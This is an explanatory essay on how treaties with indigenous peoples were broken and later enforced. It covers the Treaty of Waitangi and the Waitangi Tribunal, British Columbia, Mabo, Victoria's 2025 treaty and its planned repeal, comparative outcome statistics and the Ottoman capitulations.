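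Premier Danielle Smith called the decision "incorrect in law," according to The Spokesman-Review's *Alberta's separatists hit by legal setback as Carney seeks unity*, and her government appealed. She also called her own nonbinding vote, held on October 19, on whether to begin a process toward separation. About 75 percent chose to remain in Canada, according to unofficial results in KJZZ's *Alberta voters reject a move toward independence in referendum backing Canadian unity* (2026). The treaties had blocked the separatists' petition but not the vote, so it is unknown whether a court could have held a pro-independence majority to them.

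### What late enforcement requires

Independent courts can enforce treaties only if indigenous nations are able to bring claims before them. From 1927 to 1951, Canada made it a crime to raise money for indigenous claims without government permission. The United States had similarly barred treaty nations from its claims court. Delay can also defeat a claim even when courts are open to it. In 2024, three months before Restoule, the Supreme Court of Canada found that the Crown had given the Blood Tribe of Alberta less land than Treaty 7 required, but held that the tribe had sued too late to get anything more than a declaration. In 1985, the United States Supreme Court let the Oneidas seek damages for land that New York had bought illegally in 1795. Twenty years later, it refused to restore their authority over land they had bought back, partly because they had waited so long.

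Late enforcement also depends on the weaker party surviving long enough to sue. George Washington expected Native nations to disappear as settlement spread, which made permanent annuities seem cheap to promise. The Robinson treaties of 1850, between the Crown and the Anishinaabe, provided for smaller annuities if the Anishinaabe population fell below two-thirds of its size at signing. Instead, it grew about sixteenfold.

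A written text gives judges something definite to enforce long after everyone who made the promise is dead. Records of the negotiations can matter just as much as the text. Marshall would probably have lost if his lawyers had only the treaty's trading clause to rely on, and Boldt relied on notes of what Stevens had told the tribes.

The last requirement is a majority willing to obey. Washington's fishermen and officials resisted Boldt's ruling as stubbornly as Georgia had resisted the Supreme Court. But in 1832 the president sympathized with the state, whereas in the 1970s the federal government had brought the lawsuit and sent boats to enforce the judgment. Attitudes toward Native people had changed, and the promises had become easier to keep, because half of Washington's salmon meant a great deal to local fishermen but very little to the country as a whole. American and Canadian courts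 have much more often awarded money, fish or jurisdiction than returned land where other people now live.

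## The Treaty of Waitangi and the Waitangi Tribunal

American and Canadian judges could enforce old treaties because their countries' constitutions gave those treaties legal force. New Zealand has no single written constitution, and for more than a century its judges would not enforce the Treaty of Waitangi, which Britain made with Māori in 1840. Most of the redress has come through the Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates breaches of the treaty but can seldom order the government to remedy them.

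### Two texts

Britain had annexed Australia without the consent of its inhabitants, but Māori were too numerous and too well armed for it to do the same in New Zealand. Captain William Hobson arrived in January 1840 with a few officials and police to persuade the chiefs to accept British rule. He drew up a treaty in English, and Henry Williams, a missionary, translated it into Māori overnight with his son. The chiefs debated it at Waitangi on February 5, and more than forty signed the next day.

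Hobson's agents then took copies around the country. 1News' *Te Tiriti* (2024) reports that more than 500 chiefs signed the Māori text. *The content of the Treaty of Waitangi*, from the national museum, Te Papa, reports that 39 signed the English text, and most of them probably heard the terms explained in Māori. Some powerful chiefs never signed either text. In May, while his agents were still collecting signatures, Hobson proclaimed British sovereignty over the whole country.

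| | English text | Māori text, in translation |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble | Britain wants to protect Māori from the effects of settlement, provide for settlers and set up a government | The Queen's main promises are to secure the chiefs' authority and Māori ownership of land |
| Article 1 | The chiefs cede sovereignty | The chiefs give the Queen *kāwanatanga*, or government |
| Article 2 | Māori keep their lands, forests, fisheries and other property for as long as they wish, and the Crown alone may buy land they want to sell | The chiefs keep *tino rangatiratanga*, or full chieftainship, over their lands, villages and all their treasures, and sell land through the Queen's agent |
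| Article 3 | Māori receive royal protection and the rights of British subjects | Māori receive the Queen's protection and the same rights as the people of England |

Sovereignty was hard for Williams to translate because no single ruler governed all Māori and their language had no exact word for it. According to NZHistory, a government history website, Māori knew *kāwanatanga* from the Bible and from the *kāwana*, or governor, of New South Wales. But when Williams translated a declaration of Māori independence in 1835, he had used a stronger word, *mana*, meaning a chief's own authority and prestige, to help convey sovereign power. Historians disagree about whether he avoided *mana* in 1840 to get the chiefs to sign.

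If the chiefs ceded sovereignty, Parliament may pass any law about Māori, and Article 2 gives them little more than ordinary property rights. If they gave the Queen only a right to govern, they kept their own authority, and the Crown ought to negotiate before passing laws that limit it.

Some evidence suggests that the chiefs expected to be under the governor. Te Kēmara, who spoke against the treaty at Waitangi but signed it the next day, complained that the governor would be up high and he would be down low. But Archives New Zealand's *Ngā kōrero i te Tiriti o Waitangi reo Pākehā, reo Māori hoki* finds that those explaining the treaty emphasized its benefits and a personal bond with Queen Victoria, and played down how absolute the transfer of authority was. In 2014 the Waitangi Tribunal concluded that the chiefs who signed in February 1840 had not ceded sovereignty. The government replied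 that the Crown has sovereignty today in any case. Both could be right, since a state can acquire sovereignty by settlement and force even if no treaty ceded it.

### How Māori lost the land

The first serious breaches came within ten years. Between 1844 and 1864 the Crown bought about 34.5 million acres, most of the South Island, from the Ngāi Tahu tribe for £14,750. In the largest purchase, in 1848, its agents promised generous reserves, but officials set aside far too little land for the people to live on. As in the United States, the government was the only lawful buyer, which kept the price low.

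In the North Island, where most Māori lived, the treaty held for about twenty years. When Hobson arrived, there were perhaps 2,000 settlers and 80,000 Māori. By 1858 settlers outnumbered Māori, and many of them wanted land that Māori did not want to sell. Several tribes had just chosen a king, partly to stop land sales.

War began in Taranaki in 1860 after the governor bought land at Waitara from one chief over the objections of a more senior one. In July 1863 Governor George Grey invaded the Waikato, the center of the king's support, and eventually had more than 12,000 troops against a few thousand Māori. That year Parliament passed a law allowing the government to confiscate the land of tribes it considered to be in rebellion. The government took more than three million acres, including land belonging to people who had not fought. It later returned or paid for about half, but the land or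 money often did not go to the original owners.

Confiscation was the clearest breach of Article 2, but Māori lost much more land through the Native Land Court, which Parliament set up in the 1860s. The court replaced a community's shared rights with titles that individuals could sell. Under an act of 1865, it usually named no more than ten owners for a block of land, and they could legally sell it without asking the rest of the community. Any claimant could bring land before the court, and everyone else with an interest in it then had to appear or risk losing their share. Hearings could last for months and take place far from home, and many families sold land to pay for surveys, lawyers and food.

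Commonly cited estimates of the land left in Māori ownership are:

| Year | Māori land |
|---|---|
| 1840 | 66 million acres, nearly the whole country |
| 1852 | 34 million acres |
| 1860 | 21 million acres |
| 1891 | 11 million acres |
| 1911 | 7 million acres |
| Today | About 3.5 million acres, or 5 percent of the country |

About two-thirds of the land had therefore gone before the wars of the 1860s, mostly through purchases in the thinly populated South Island.

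The courts did not help Māori. Wi Parata, a leader of the Ngāti Toa tribe, sued to recover land the tribe had given the Anglican church for a school that the church never built. The Waitangi Tribunal's *Te Tinihanga o Ngā Mātāpono* (2026) recounts how Chief Justice James Prendergast rejected his claim in 1877, calling the treaty "a simple nullity" and Māori "primitive barbarians." The Privy Council in London, then New Zealand's final court of appeal, criticized the decision in the early twentieth century. But in 1941 it held that nobody could enforce the treaty in court unless Parliament had written it into a statute.

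### The Tribunal and the Lands case

Māori protest revived in the late 1960s, and in 1975 thousands of people marched the length of the North Island over the loss of Māori land. Parliament created the Waitangi Tribunal that year. Any Māori could complain to it that the Crown had harmed them by breaching the principles of the treaty, but only about events from 1975 onward, and Māori had lost most of their land before then. In 1985 Parliament let the Tribunal investigate claims about events as far back as 1840.

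Parliament referred to the treaty's "principles" because the two texts differ. As Waikato Regional Council's *Meaning of the Treaty* explains, the Tribunal works out the principles from the surrounding circumstances, what people said at the time and what each side wanted. This let the Tribunal hear claims without choosing one text over the other, but also left a great deal to its members' judgment, which later became a political issue.

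The courts began to enforce these principles in 1987. The year before, the government had planned to move state land and forests into companies that could sell them. After claimants warned the Tribunal that this could leave the Crown with no land to return, Parliament added a section to the State-Owned Enterprises Act saying that nothing in the Act let the Crown act inconsistently with the principles of the treaty. The New Zealand Maori Council sued, and in the Lands case the Court of Appeal ruled unanimously that the Crown could not transfer the land without a system for protecting Māori claims. The judges compared the treaty to a partnership in which each side owed the other good faith.

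The two sides then agreed on a safeguard, which Parliament enacted in 1988. State companies could sell the land, but the title would carry a notice that the Tribunal could order the Crown to take the land back for Māori, even from a private buyer. A 1989 law gave the Tribunal a similar power over land under state forests.

Outside those cases and a few others, the Tribunal can only report its findings and recommend what the Crown should do, because the 1975 act made it a commission of inquiry. Parliament could give it more power, as it did in 1988, but has mostly chosen not to. In 1993 Parliament barred the Tribunal from recommending the return of most private land. Defenders of this arrangement argue that elected governments should decide how to spend public money. Its drawback is that the Crown decides how to remedy its own breaches of the treaty.

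The Tribunal's power to make binding orders can matter even if it is rarely used. In 1998 the Tribunal ordered the return of land in the town of Tūrangi, effective after ninety days. The Crown and the claimants settled before then.

### From claim to settlement

The Tribunal usually groups historical claims by district. It commissions research, hears witnesses (often at Māori meeting places) and publishes a report. The claimants then choose negotiators and bargain with the government, though some groups skip the hearings and go straight to negotiation. If the two sides agree, the group's members vote on a deed of settlement, and Parliament passes a law to put it into effect. The group gives up its historical claims for good in return for an apology, money, land and a continuing role in managing places such as rivers.

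Settling a claim can be very slow. In the 1860s the Crown confiscated land at Tauranga from Ngāti Ranginui and others. The Crown and Ngāti Ranginui initialed a settlement deed in June 2012, and the settlement law took effect thirteen years later. In the deed, the Crown admitted that the confiscation had contributed to poverty, poor housing and poor health.

Two large early settlements, with Waikato-Tainui in 1995 and Ngāi Tahu in 1997, were worth NZ$170 million each. Both tribes worried that groups that held out longer would get a better deal, so each got a clause entitling it to a fixed share of everything the Crown paid in all settlements beyond a total of $1 billion in 1994 dollars. The share was about 17 percent for Waikato-Tainui and 16 percent for Ngāi Tahu. The total passed $1 billion in 2012, and both tribes have received more money since. The clause meant that the tribes would not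 lose out by settling early and did not have to trust the Crown to be fair to them later.

The Crown has paid somewhat more than $2.5 billion across all groups, roughly what the New Zealand government now spends in a week. Waikato-Tainui's negotiators valued its lost land at about $12 billion, so its original $170 million settlement covered about 1.4 percent of the loss. Ngāi Tahu estimated its losses at more than $20 billion, so its settlement covered less than 1 percent. These estimates came from claimants and depend on how one values land that others have since improved. But even if they are five times too high, the payments were a small fraction of the losses.

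Settlements include commitments as well as money. *Te Tinihanga o Ngā Mātāpono* cites the Auditor-General's 2025 finding that about 150 public bodies owe some 12,000 separate commitments under around 80 settlements. Ngāi Tahu has built its payment into assets of about $2 billion. On the grades used for other treaties, the Crown broke its guarantee of land and chiefly authority, and Māori have belatedly got a modest part of it enforced.

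### The Treaty Principles Bill

By 2024 at least forty acts referred to the treaty's principles, but Parliament had never defined them. ACT, a small libertarian party, joined a coalition government led by the center-right National Party in 2023 and proposed a bill to do so. The Spinoff's *Where political parties stand on Te Tiriti o Waitangi* summarizes the bill's three principles: Parliament would be sovereign, everyone would have equal legal rights, and the Crown would protect the rights that tribes had in 1840 where settlements recognized them. The definitions would have taken effect only if voters approved them in a referendum.

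ACT's leader, David Seymour, reasonably complained that unelected judges and Tribunal members had been making constitutional law. They had made "partnership" central to how the state treats Māori, though the word appears in neither the English nor the Māori text. ACT also believes that the chiefs ceded sovereignty completely, that rights should not depend on ancestry, and that the government should help people according to need. Supporters could also cite the second article of the Māori text, which addresses the chiefs, the tribes and "all the people of New Zealand." Seymour took this as a promise to everyone.

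Opponents replied that in 1840 the phrase meant Māori, since the treaty deals with settlers separately. They also objected to limiting the tribes' 1840 rights to those the Crown had already agreed to in a settlement, because this would leave tribes that had not settled with almost nothing to rely on. Above all, they thought it wrong for one party to a treaty to redefine it by a vote in which its own side had a large majority. A referendum is a poor way for citizens to decide what they owe a minority, even though it is a fair way to choose a policy.

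Tens of thousands of people marched to Parliament against the bill in November 2024. A parliamentary committee received some 300,000 submissions, about 90 percent of them opposed, though people who write to a committee are not a representative sample of voters. National had promised ACT its support only for the first vote. On April 10, 2025, Parliament defeated the bill by 112 votes to 11, with only ACT in favor.

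### Weakening the treaty clauses

The government was already working on a less conspicuous change. In its coalition agreement with New Zealand First, a nationalist party, National had promised to review laws that mention the treaty's principles and either replace the references with specific wording or remove them. New Zealand First objected to what it called "mission creep." The aim was not necessarily hostile to Māori, since specific duties can be easier to follow and enforce than vague ones.

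On February 23, 2026, Cabinet decided to change the treaty clauses in nineteen acts. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Review of legislation including reference to the principles of the Treaty*, officials would in future only have to "take into account" the principles, so they could consider them and then decide against them. Some acts had required them to "give effect to" the principles, which means achieving a result. Cabinet also planned to repeal several clauses, including one in the law on smoking, which Māori had campaigned for because smoking kills so many of them.

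Under the plan, Cabinet chose only two clauses to make more specific, and the justice minister, Paul Goldsmith, later decided to leave one of them as general as before. Deleting a clause may also have little effect, because courts since 1987 have sometimes considered the treaty when interpreting laws that do not mention it. In 2021 the Supreme Court said that Parliament must be quite clear if it wants to stop officials from respecting the treaty's principles.

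Ngāti Hine, a northern tribe, brought a claim in April. The Tribunal had reason to hurry because it cannot investigate a bill once the government introduces it in Parliament. It heard the case in June and reported on July 31. It found that ministers had consulted no Māori before deciding, had not informed themselves of the effects, and had put their coalition agreement ahead of sound policy. The advice they received was overwhelmingly that the changes would make the law less clear. The Waitangi Tribunal (2026) concluded that the decision breached the principles of good government and active protection, and that passing the changes would be a further breach. It recommended that the government stop and design any reform with Māori.

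The Crown chose not to cross-examine the claimants' witnesses, so their predictions of harm went largely untested. The findings about how ministers made the decision are more reliable because the government's own papers support them.

The report also describes how a government can weaken a settlement without amending it. Cabinet had excluded settlement laws from the review, but Charlie Rahiri of Ngāti Ranginui testified that his tribe had pushed less hard for specific terms because general laws already protected its interests. Similarly, many settlements returned forest land, which a later emissions trading scheme made expensive for owners to clear for other uses. In 2009 Parliament added a treaty clause to the climate law with support from the Māori Party, which complained that the Crown had not told Ngāi Tahu about the likely cost before the tribe settled. Cabinet later decided to weaken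 that clause, along with others.

The government rejected the findings. Prime Minister Christopher Luxon told Te Ao Māori News that he wanted consistency and certainty about the Crown's obligations. Goldsmith said that voters had elected the government to make such changes and that the Tribunal tended to say "everything we've done is wrong." Seymour accused the Tribunal of behaving like an alternative government. But ministers had run out of time to pass a bill before the election, and the Labour Party promised to drop the reforms if it won.

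### The election of November 2026

ETV Bharat's *Deadlocked Final Result In New Zealand's Election Leaves Centrist Newcomer* (2026) reports that in the final count, National, ACT and New Zealand First won 65 of the 130 seats, one short of a majority. Labour, the Greens and Te Pāti Māori, a Māori rights party, won 58, and Opportunity, a new centrist party, won the other seven.

The Tribunal's future may depend on the negotiations. Te Ao Māori News' *Where the parties stand on Māori policy as post-election talks loom* (2026) sets out what each party campaigned for:

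- ACT would stop the Tribunal from reviewing current policy and close it once it has finished the historical claims.
- New Zealand First would abolish it within 100 days and give the remaining historical claims to a new commission.
- The Greens and Te Pāti Māori would make its recommendations binding.
- Opportunity would honour existing settlements and give the treaty more weight in lawmaking.

It is unclear how firmly the Opportunity party would defend the Tribunal. *Untangling the spider's web of coalition negotiations* (Chapman, 2026) lists leaving the Tribunal alone among the party's bottom lines, but Te Ao Māori News reports that the party's treaty policy was not one of them.

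At the start of December, a forum representing 94 tribal bodies urged New Zealand First to negotiate with Labour, even though New Zealand First wanted to abolish the Tribunal. The forum warned in an open letter that any coalition with ACT "risks undermining durable Treaty Settlements" (Te Ao Māori News, *Iwi chairs urge NZ First to open talks with Labour*, 2026). Before the election, Labour had ruled out working with New Zealand First, and its leader said on December 1 that its position had not changed. Luxon's government remained in office as a caretaker, which by convention cannot make significant decisions on its own except in an emergency.

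## Settler colonies with and without treaties

New Zealand's governments broke much of the Treaty of Waitangi, but Māori could still hold them to it later, whereas Aboriginal Australians had no treaty to invoke. Quillette (2025), an opinion magazine, counts seventy historic treaties between the Crown and native peoples in Canada, one in New Zealand and none in Australia. Britain colonized all three, so comparing them gives some evidence of whether a broken treaty is better than none. That evidence is much weaker because Britain tended to make treaties with peoples who were already hard to defeat.

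### Why Britain made a treaty in New Zealand but not in Australia

Britain took Australia without asking its inhabitants, though that was not the original plan. In 1768 the government secretly ordered James Cook to claim useful places in any southern continent only "with the consent of the natives," if there were any. When officials considered sending convicts to West Africa in the 1780s, they began by negotiating to buy an island in the Gambia River. Yet in 1787 they ordered the first governor of New South Wales simply to land, protect his people from attack and start farming.

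The legal historian Stuart Banner tries to explain this change in *Why Terra Nullius* (2005). *Terra nullius* is Latin for land that belongs to nobody. Cook and the naturalist Joseph Banks reported that Australia had very few people, and Banks guessed that the interior, which he had never seen, had none. They also reported that the inhabitants did not farm, and educated Britons believed that property in land began with farming. Banks told a government committee that 500 men could land without serious resistance. He doubted that Britain could buy the land, because the people he met had shown no interest in British goods.

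Military weakness may have mattered more than the lack of farming. The United States soon began buying land from Plains peoples who did not farm either, partly because fighting them would have cost more. Māori farmed, traded eagerly and had thousands of muskets by 1840, so Britain had strong reasons to negotiate with them.

Timing mattered too. By the 1830s humanitarians had real influence in London, and some condemned what Britain had done in Australia. But Australian landowners held their land under grants from the Crown, and recognizing Aboriginal ownership would have cast doubt on their titles by implying that the Crown had never owned the land. Recognition had therefore become far harder than it would have been in 1788. Publishers Weekly's *Possessing the Pacific*, a review of Banner's later book on the wider region, lists the speed of white settlement and the political organization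 of native peoples alongside farming as the main reasons colonists acquired land so differently from place to place.

Cook and Banks were wrong about a good deal. The interior was inhabited, and many Aboriginal groups fought the settlers for decades. The National Library of Australia's *Challenging terra nullius* describes the writer Bruce Pascoe's argument that Aboriginal people also sowed crops, stored food and lived in settlements. His critics say he greatly exaggerates this. Whether or not he is right, British policy in 1787 depended on what officials believed at the time.

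### Batman's treaty of 1835

In May 1835 John Batman, a sheep farmer from Tasmania, crossed to the bay where Melbourne now stands. He returned in June with documents that he claimed local leaders had signed, transferring some 500,000 hectares to him and his partners. In exchange he had given blankets, knives, axes and flour, and promised more every year.

Most historians consider the documents unreliable, according to *Statewide Treaty Bill 2025*, a briefing for the state parliament of Victoria (Aroozoo, Florence and colleagues, 2025). The briefing cites an official inquiry's finding that the Kulin nations, who owned the land, thought they were giving Batman temporary access, much as they gave it to other visitors.

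Governor Richard Bourke of New South Wales annulled Batman's treaty within three months, on the ground that only the Crown could make one. The governments of the United States and New Zealand used the same rule to become the only buyers of Indigenous land. Bourke instead declared the land unoccupied Crown land, which left the government with nothing to buy. The National Library of Australia notes that accepting the treaty would have meant admitting that the Wurundjeri, one of the Kulin nations, owned their land, which would have undercut the basis of British colonization.

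Batman and his partners stayed after the annulment, and the government opened the district to settlement in 1836. By the early 1850s disease, killings and the loss of food sources had reduced Victoria's Aboriginal population from probably more than 10,000 to about 2,000. The government had rejected Batman's very poor terms but gave the Kulin even less.

### British Columbia

In British Columbia, peoples with and without treaties lived side by side under the same government. Between 1850 and 1854, James Douglas of the fur-trading Hudson's Bay Company, which ran the colony of Vancouver Island, made fourteen treaties covering about 3 percent of the island. He had chiefs put their marks on blank paper and added the text afterwards, adapting it from a deed for Māori land. The treaties gave the land to "the white people for ever," except for the nations' villages and fields, and let the nations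 fish as before and hunt on unoccupied land.

Douglas then ran short of money, and London would not pay for more treaties. Later officials denied that the other nations had any land to sell. Apart from an 1899 treaty covering the province's northeast, nobody made another until the Nisga'a, from the northwest coast, reached an agreement that took effect in 2000.

The Douglas treaties proved useful in court. In 1964 judges acquitted two men from Nanaimo of hunting deer out of season because an 1854 treaty protected their hunting. In the 1980s a nation near Victoria used its treaty fishing right to stop a developer from building a marina.

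Nations without treaties eventually won recognition of their title to land, which is potentially more valuable than what the treaties gave. In 1973 six of the seven judges of the Supreme Court of Canada accepted that the Nisga'a had owned their land before colonization, though the Nisga'a lost the case. In 2014 the same court declared that the Tsilhqot'in, who had never ceded their territory, still held title to about 1,750 square kilometers of it. In 2025 a provincial judge recognized Cowichan title to about 300 hectares near Vancouver, including land that private owners held, and the governments appealed. The nations that signed Douglas's treaties have a harder time claiming title because the texts record a sale.

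So a treaty can leave a people worse off in court than having no treaty, if judges enforce the cession. But the advantage of having no treaty took more than a century to appear, and it depended on judges accepting that indigenous peoples had owned land. Until then, the nations without treaties had small reserves, and the province granted the rest of their land to others.

### Mabo and native title

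Australian judges did not recognise native title, meaning land rights that come from a people's own laws and customs, until 1992. Eddie Mabo and other islanders from the Torres Strait, between Australia and New Guinea, had sued Queensland ten years earlier to establish that they owned their island. The High Court ruled six to one that native title had survived British annexation and still existed wherever a people had kept its connection to the land and no government had extinguished its title.

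Mabo did not affect British sovereignty. Lavery (2015) finds it incongruous that the judges rejected *terra nullius* as a basis for denying Aboriginal property but left it in place as the basis of Britain's claim to govern. Native title was also easy to lose. A government extinguished it whenever it sold the land outright, so there is hardly any left in the cities and the best farming country. Claimants also had to show that they still observed their traditional laws, which left the people who had suffered most with the weakest claims. The Yorta Yorta of the Murray River lost their claim in 2002 because the courts found that they had stopped observing these laws, largely as a result of colonization.

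A treaty records a right at a particular date, and claimants can rely on it without proving that their customs survived. But Mabo shows that a people can gain legal recognition of its land without signing a treaty.

### Outcomes in four countries

Statistics agencies in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States publish figures comparing indigenous people with the rest of the population. The agencies use different definitions and years, so the figures below are better for finding large differences than for ranking the countries.

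| Country | Land | Life expectancy gap | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Some legal right to more than half the country | 8.8 years for men and 8.1 for women (2020–2022) | Median weekly household income, adjusted for household size, of A$830, against A$1,080 for others (2021) |
| New Zealand | Māori land is about 5 percent of the country | 7.5 years for men and 7.3 for women (2017–2019) | Median personal income of NZ$24,300, against NZ$31,800 nationally (2018) |
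| Canada | About 6 percent under modern treaties, plus reserves of well under 1 percent | 8.9 years for First Nations men and 9.6 for women, measured at age one (2011) | 18.8 percent in low-income households, against 10.7 percent of others (2020) |
| United States | About 2.5 percent held in trust, plus land owned by Alaska Native corporations | 8.3 years below the national figure (2023) | 25 percent in poverty, against 11.5 percent nationally (2022) |

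Australia, which had no treaties, has by far the largest area of land under some kind of indigenous right. But area is a poor measure of what a people has kept. Much of this land is desert or remote savanna that few settlers wanted, and over large parts of it indigenous people have only a right to share the land, for example to hunt or hold ceremonies.

The gaps in life expectancy range from about seven to ten years. New Zealand's is the smallest, but it is only about a year smaller than Australia's, and a different method could easily produce that difference. The poverty and income figures are even harder to compare, but they are no evidence that signing a treaty in the eighteenth or nineteenth century was enough to bring a people close to equality.

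### Why the effect of a treaty is hard to measure

If New Zealand's smaller gap is real, the treaty may not be the cause. Māori were a majority when they signed it and are still more than a sixth of the population, compared with about 4 percent for Indigenous Australians. The same strength that got Māori a treaty could have won them seats in Parliament and protected some of their land without one, so the comparison with Australia probably overstates the treaty's effect.

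Fiji's history suggests that the number of settlers matters a great deal. Its chiefs ceded the islands to Britain in 1874, and a British governor then restricted land sales. Fijians still own nearly nine-tenths of the land. Settlers never became a majority in Fiji, but in New Zealand they did within twenty years of a treaty that guaranteed Māori their land.

California's eighteen unratified treaties come closer to a fair test of whether treaties helped, since those nations had agreed to terms and then got nothing. Their population fell from perhaps 150,000 in 1846 to about 30,000 by 1870. But the gold rush would have put enormous pressure on their reservations even if the Senate had approved the treaties, as a later gold rush did to the Sioux in the Black Hills, whose treaty had been ratified.

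*Effects of Land Dispossession and Forced Migration on Indigenous Peoples in North America* (Farrell, Burow and colleagues, *Science*, 2021) compared the historical and present-day lands of tribes in what is now the United States. It found that the tribes had lost 98.9 percent of their land overall. About 42 percent of the tribes in the historical records have no federally or state-recognized land today. The rest hold an average of 2.6 percent of their former area, and the average distance between a tribe's old and new lands is 239 kilometers. The present lands are more exposed to extreme heat and less likely to contain valuable oil and gas.

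These losses happened in the country that signed the most treaties of the four, so treaties did not prevent dispossession. But Farrell and colleagues did not set out to compare tribes with and without treaties, and their figures cannot show whether treaties reduced or increased the losses.

In *Do Better Property Rights Improve Local Income?* (2015), the economist Fernando Aragón studied the modern treaties that Canada has signed since the 1970s. He compared the change in incomes in communities that got a treaty with the change over the same period in communities that did not. If incomes rose by 20 percent in the first group and 12 percent in the second, for example, the estimated effect of the treaties would be 8 percentage points. This method removes the effect of permanent differences between the groups, such as remoteness. Aragón found that the treaties raised real incomes, and he attributed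 this to clearer ownership, which makes it easier for companies and communities to agree on projects.

Aragón's method cannot separate the effect of a treaty from the effects of other changes that happen at the same time. The Cree of northern Quebec got their treaty in 1975, after going to court to stop a huge hydroelectric project on their land. Such a project brings jobs as well as a reason to negotiate, so some of the gain could come from the project rather than the treaty. *Governing for All Victorians Means All Victorians* (Westerman, 2026) cites a Canadian government evaluation that found larger gains in income, housing and employment among communities with modern treaties and self-government, but communities that can complete such long negotiations may already be better organized than others. Still, both findings point in the same direction, and modern treaties generally come with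 money, clear land titles and a government able to deliver services, most of which older treaties lacked.

### Victoria's treaty of 2025

The Australian state of Victoria signed a treaty with an elected assembly of its First Peoples in November 2025. Hamilton and Hobbs, in *Treaty-Making in Australia and Considerations for Canada*, call it the first formal Indigenous treaty negotiated in Australia. The state had spent almost ten years preparing. Hobbs (2025), in *Victoria’s groundbreaking treaty could reshape Australia’s relationship with First Peoples*, considers this preparation vital because it gave the government time to understand what a treaty means in practice.

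The treaty dealt mainly with institutions. As Aroozoo and colleagues describe the law that put it into effect, a permanent body called Gellung Warl would have three parts:

- The First Peoples' Assembly would represent Aboriginal Victorians, address Parliament every year and meet the Cabinet. Members of Parliament would have to state whether each bill they introduced was compatible with the treaty.
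- A truth-telling body would continue to investigate historical injustices.
- An independent commission would monitor how well the state was improving First Peoples' lives.

None of these could veto a law. In October 2025, while Parliament was still debating the bill, the opposition Coalition of the Liberal and National parties nonetheless promised to repeal the law within 100 days of winning office. It argued that the treaty was not the "best way to close the gap" in living standards, according to the National Indigenous Times' *Victorian Opposition vows to scrap Treaty within 100 days if elected*. It proposed a government department and an advisory body instead. AAP notes that the advisory body's members would not be elected and that no law would make the body permanent.

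Gellung Warl started work in May 2026. On November 28, the Coalition won the state election. Semblen's *Victorian state election, November 28, 2026* cites projections, reported by the BBC, that it would win at least 66 of the 88 lower-house seats. According to NITV's *First Nations Department to go ahead* (2026), the new premier, Jess Wilson, confirmed that repeal would go ahead. One Nation, a right-wing populist party that also campaigned for repeal, looked likely to hold the balance of power in the upper house.

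By December 4 Parliament had not yet repealed the law. Members of Gellung Warl met that week on Yorta Yorta land to discuss how to work with a government that wants to abolish their organization. NITV's *'Lots of emotions'* (2026) reports that Gellung Warl's leaders had been promised another meeting with Wilson but had no date for it.

If the Coalition keeps to its timetable, the treaty's institutions will be gone about sixteen months after the signing. An ordinary majority can end them because Australia has no equivalent of the constitutional protection that Canada gives treaty rights. Aboriginal Victorians also have little to withhold in response. They gave up no land in the treaty, so they would lose none if it ended, and the state would have none to return.

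## The Ottoman capitulations

Victoria's government can end its treaty because it is still far stronger than the people it signed with. The Ottoman sultans, who ruled much of southeastern Europe, the Middle East and North Africa from Istanbul, had lost that advantage over the European powers by the nineteenth century and could not take back the trading privileges they had granted earlier.

### Grants from a position of strength

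Europeans called these grants capitulations, after *capitula*, the Latin word for the chapters of a text. The name had nothing to do with surrender. In form, a capitulation was a promise by the sultan, and he expected the other ruler's friendship in return. It bound only the sultan who made it, so each new sultan confirmed it when he came to the throne. Merchants from a favored country received three main privileges:

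- **Low duties.** They paid a fixed customs duty, at first usually 5 percent of a cargo's value and later 3 percent.
- **Their own courts.** Their ambassador or consul judged disputes among them. This was an early form of extraterritoriality, which Western powers later imposed on East Asia.
- **Tax exemption.** They did not pay the poll tax that non-Muslim subjects owed. A foreigner who stayed longer than a year would normally have become a subject and owed it too, so the exemption let merchants stay as long as they liked.

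Venice had obtained such terms in the fifteenth century. France received its first grant for the whole empire in 1569 and England in 1580. England got its duty cut to 3 percent in 1601. The Dutch received the same rate in 1612 and France in 1673.

The sultans had good reasons to grant generous terms. *Ottoman Justice and Political Economy of Empires* (Stefini, 2025) lists customs revenue, luxuries for the rich, and tin, lead and iron for the army. The sultans also wanted allies against the Habsburg rulers of Austria and Spain, and the capitulations had more articles on politics than on trade. Until the late eighteenth century, European merchants were few and hardly competed with Ottoman craftsmen.

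A European in a dispute with an Ottoman subject still had to go to an Ottoman court. Stefini studied 765 orders that the sultan's council issued about Venetian affairs between 1604 and 1628. More than a third dealt with officials who had mistreated Venetians, for instance by overcharging them or seizing their goods. The council also changed the rules of evidence in the Venetians' favor. An Ottoman who sued a Venetian over a contract needed a judge's document and could not rely on witnesses alone.

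These orders show that local officials often ignored the capitulations and that the sultan's council intervened to correct them. Most of the orders were replies to the Venetian ambassador's complaints, so they don't show how often the corrections worked. But the council plainly wanted the promises kept, because the empire profited from the trade.

### The permanent grant of 1740

In 1739 a French ambassador helped negotiate a peace that returned Belgrade to the Ottomans. Sultan Mahmud I rewarded France the next year with a new capitulation that also bound his successors. Later sultans no longer had to confirm it, so they lost a regular opportunity to change its terms or let it lapse.

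Mahmud probably thought this was a small concession. New sultans had routinely confirmed the existing grants anyway, and France was a useful friend. He and his successors also made grants to Naples, Denmark and Prussia, partly to balance French influence, so more states had privileges to defend. By 1774, a European state could demand such privileges after defeating the Ottomans in a war, as Russia did when it obtained trading rights like those of France and Britain.

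Even a permanent grant could lapse in wartime. When Napoleon invaded Egypt in 1798, the sultan declared war on France, arrested French merchants and seized their property. He could do this because Britain and Russia supported him. France recovered its capitulations when it made peace in 1802.

### Protection for sale

European embassies and consulates employed non-Muslim Ottomans, mainly Greeks, Armenians and Jews, as interpreters. Each interpreter needed a *berat*, a license from the sultan that gave him tax exemptions and access to European law. During the eighteenth century, ambassadors and consuls began selling these licenses to merchants who did no interpreting.

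Artunç (2015), in *The Price of Legal Institutions*, collected the prices of British and French berats from archives. The prices were high and varied by country. Some merchants bought several berats so that they could move a dispute to whichever court suited them. By the early 1800s, Artunç finds, berat holders had driven other groups out of the trade between Europe and the Ottoman Empire.

Merchants valued the privileges, but a berat combined tax relief with legal options, so its price alone does not show how much each was worth to them. Access to European law did not transform how Ottomans did business. The typical Ottoman firm remained a small family enterprise, according to the abstract of an earlier paper by Artunç quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Cihan Artunç is studying legal pluralism in the Ottoman Empire* (2014).

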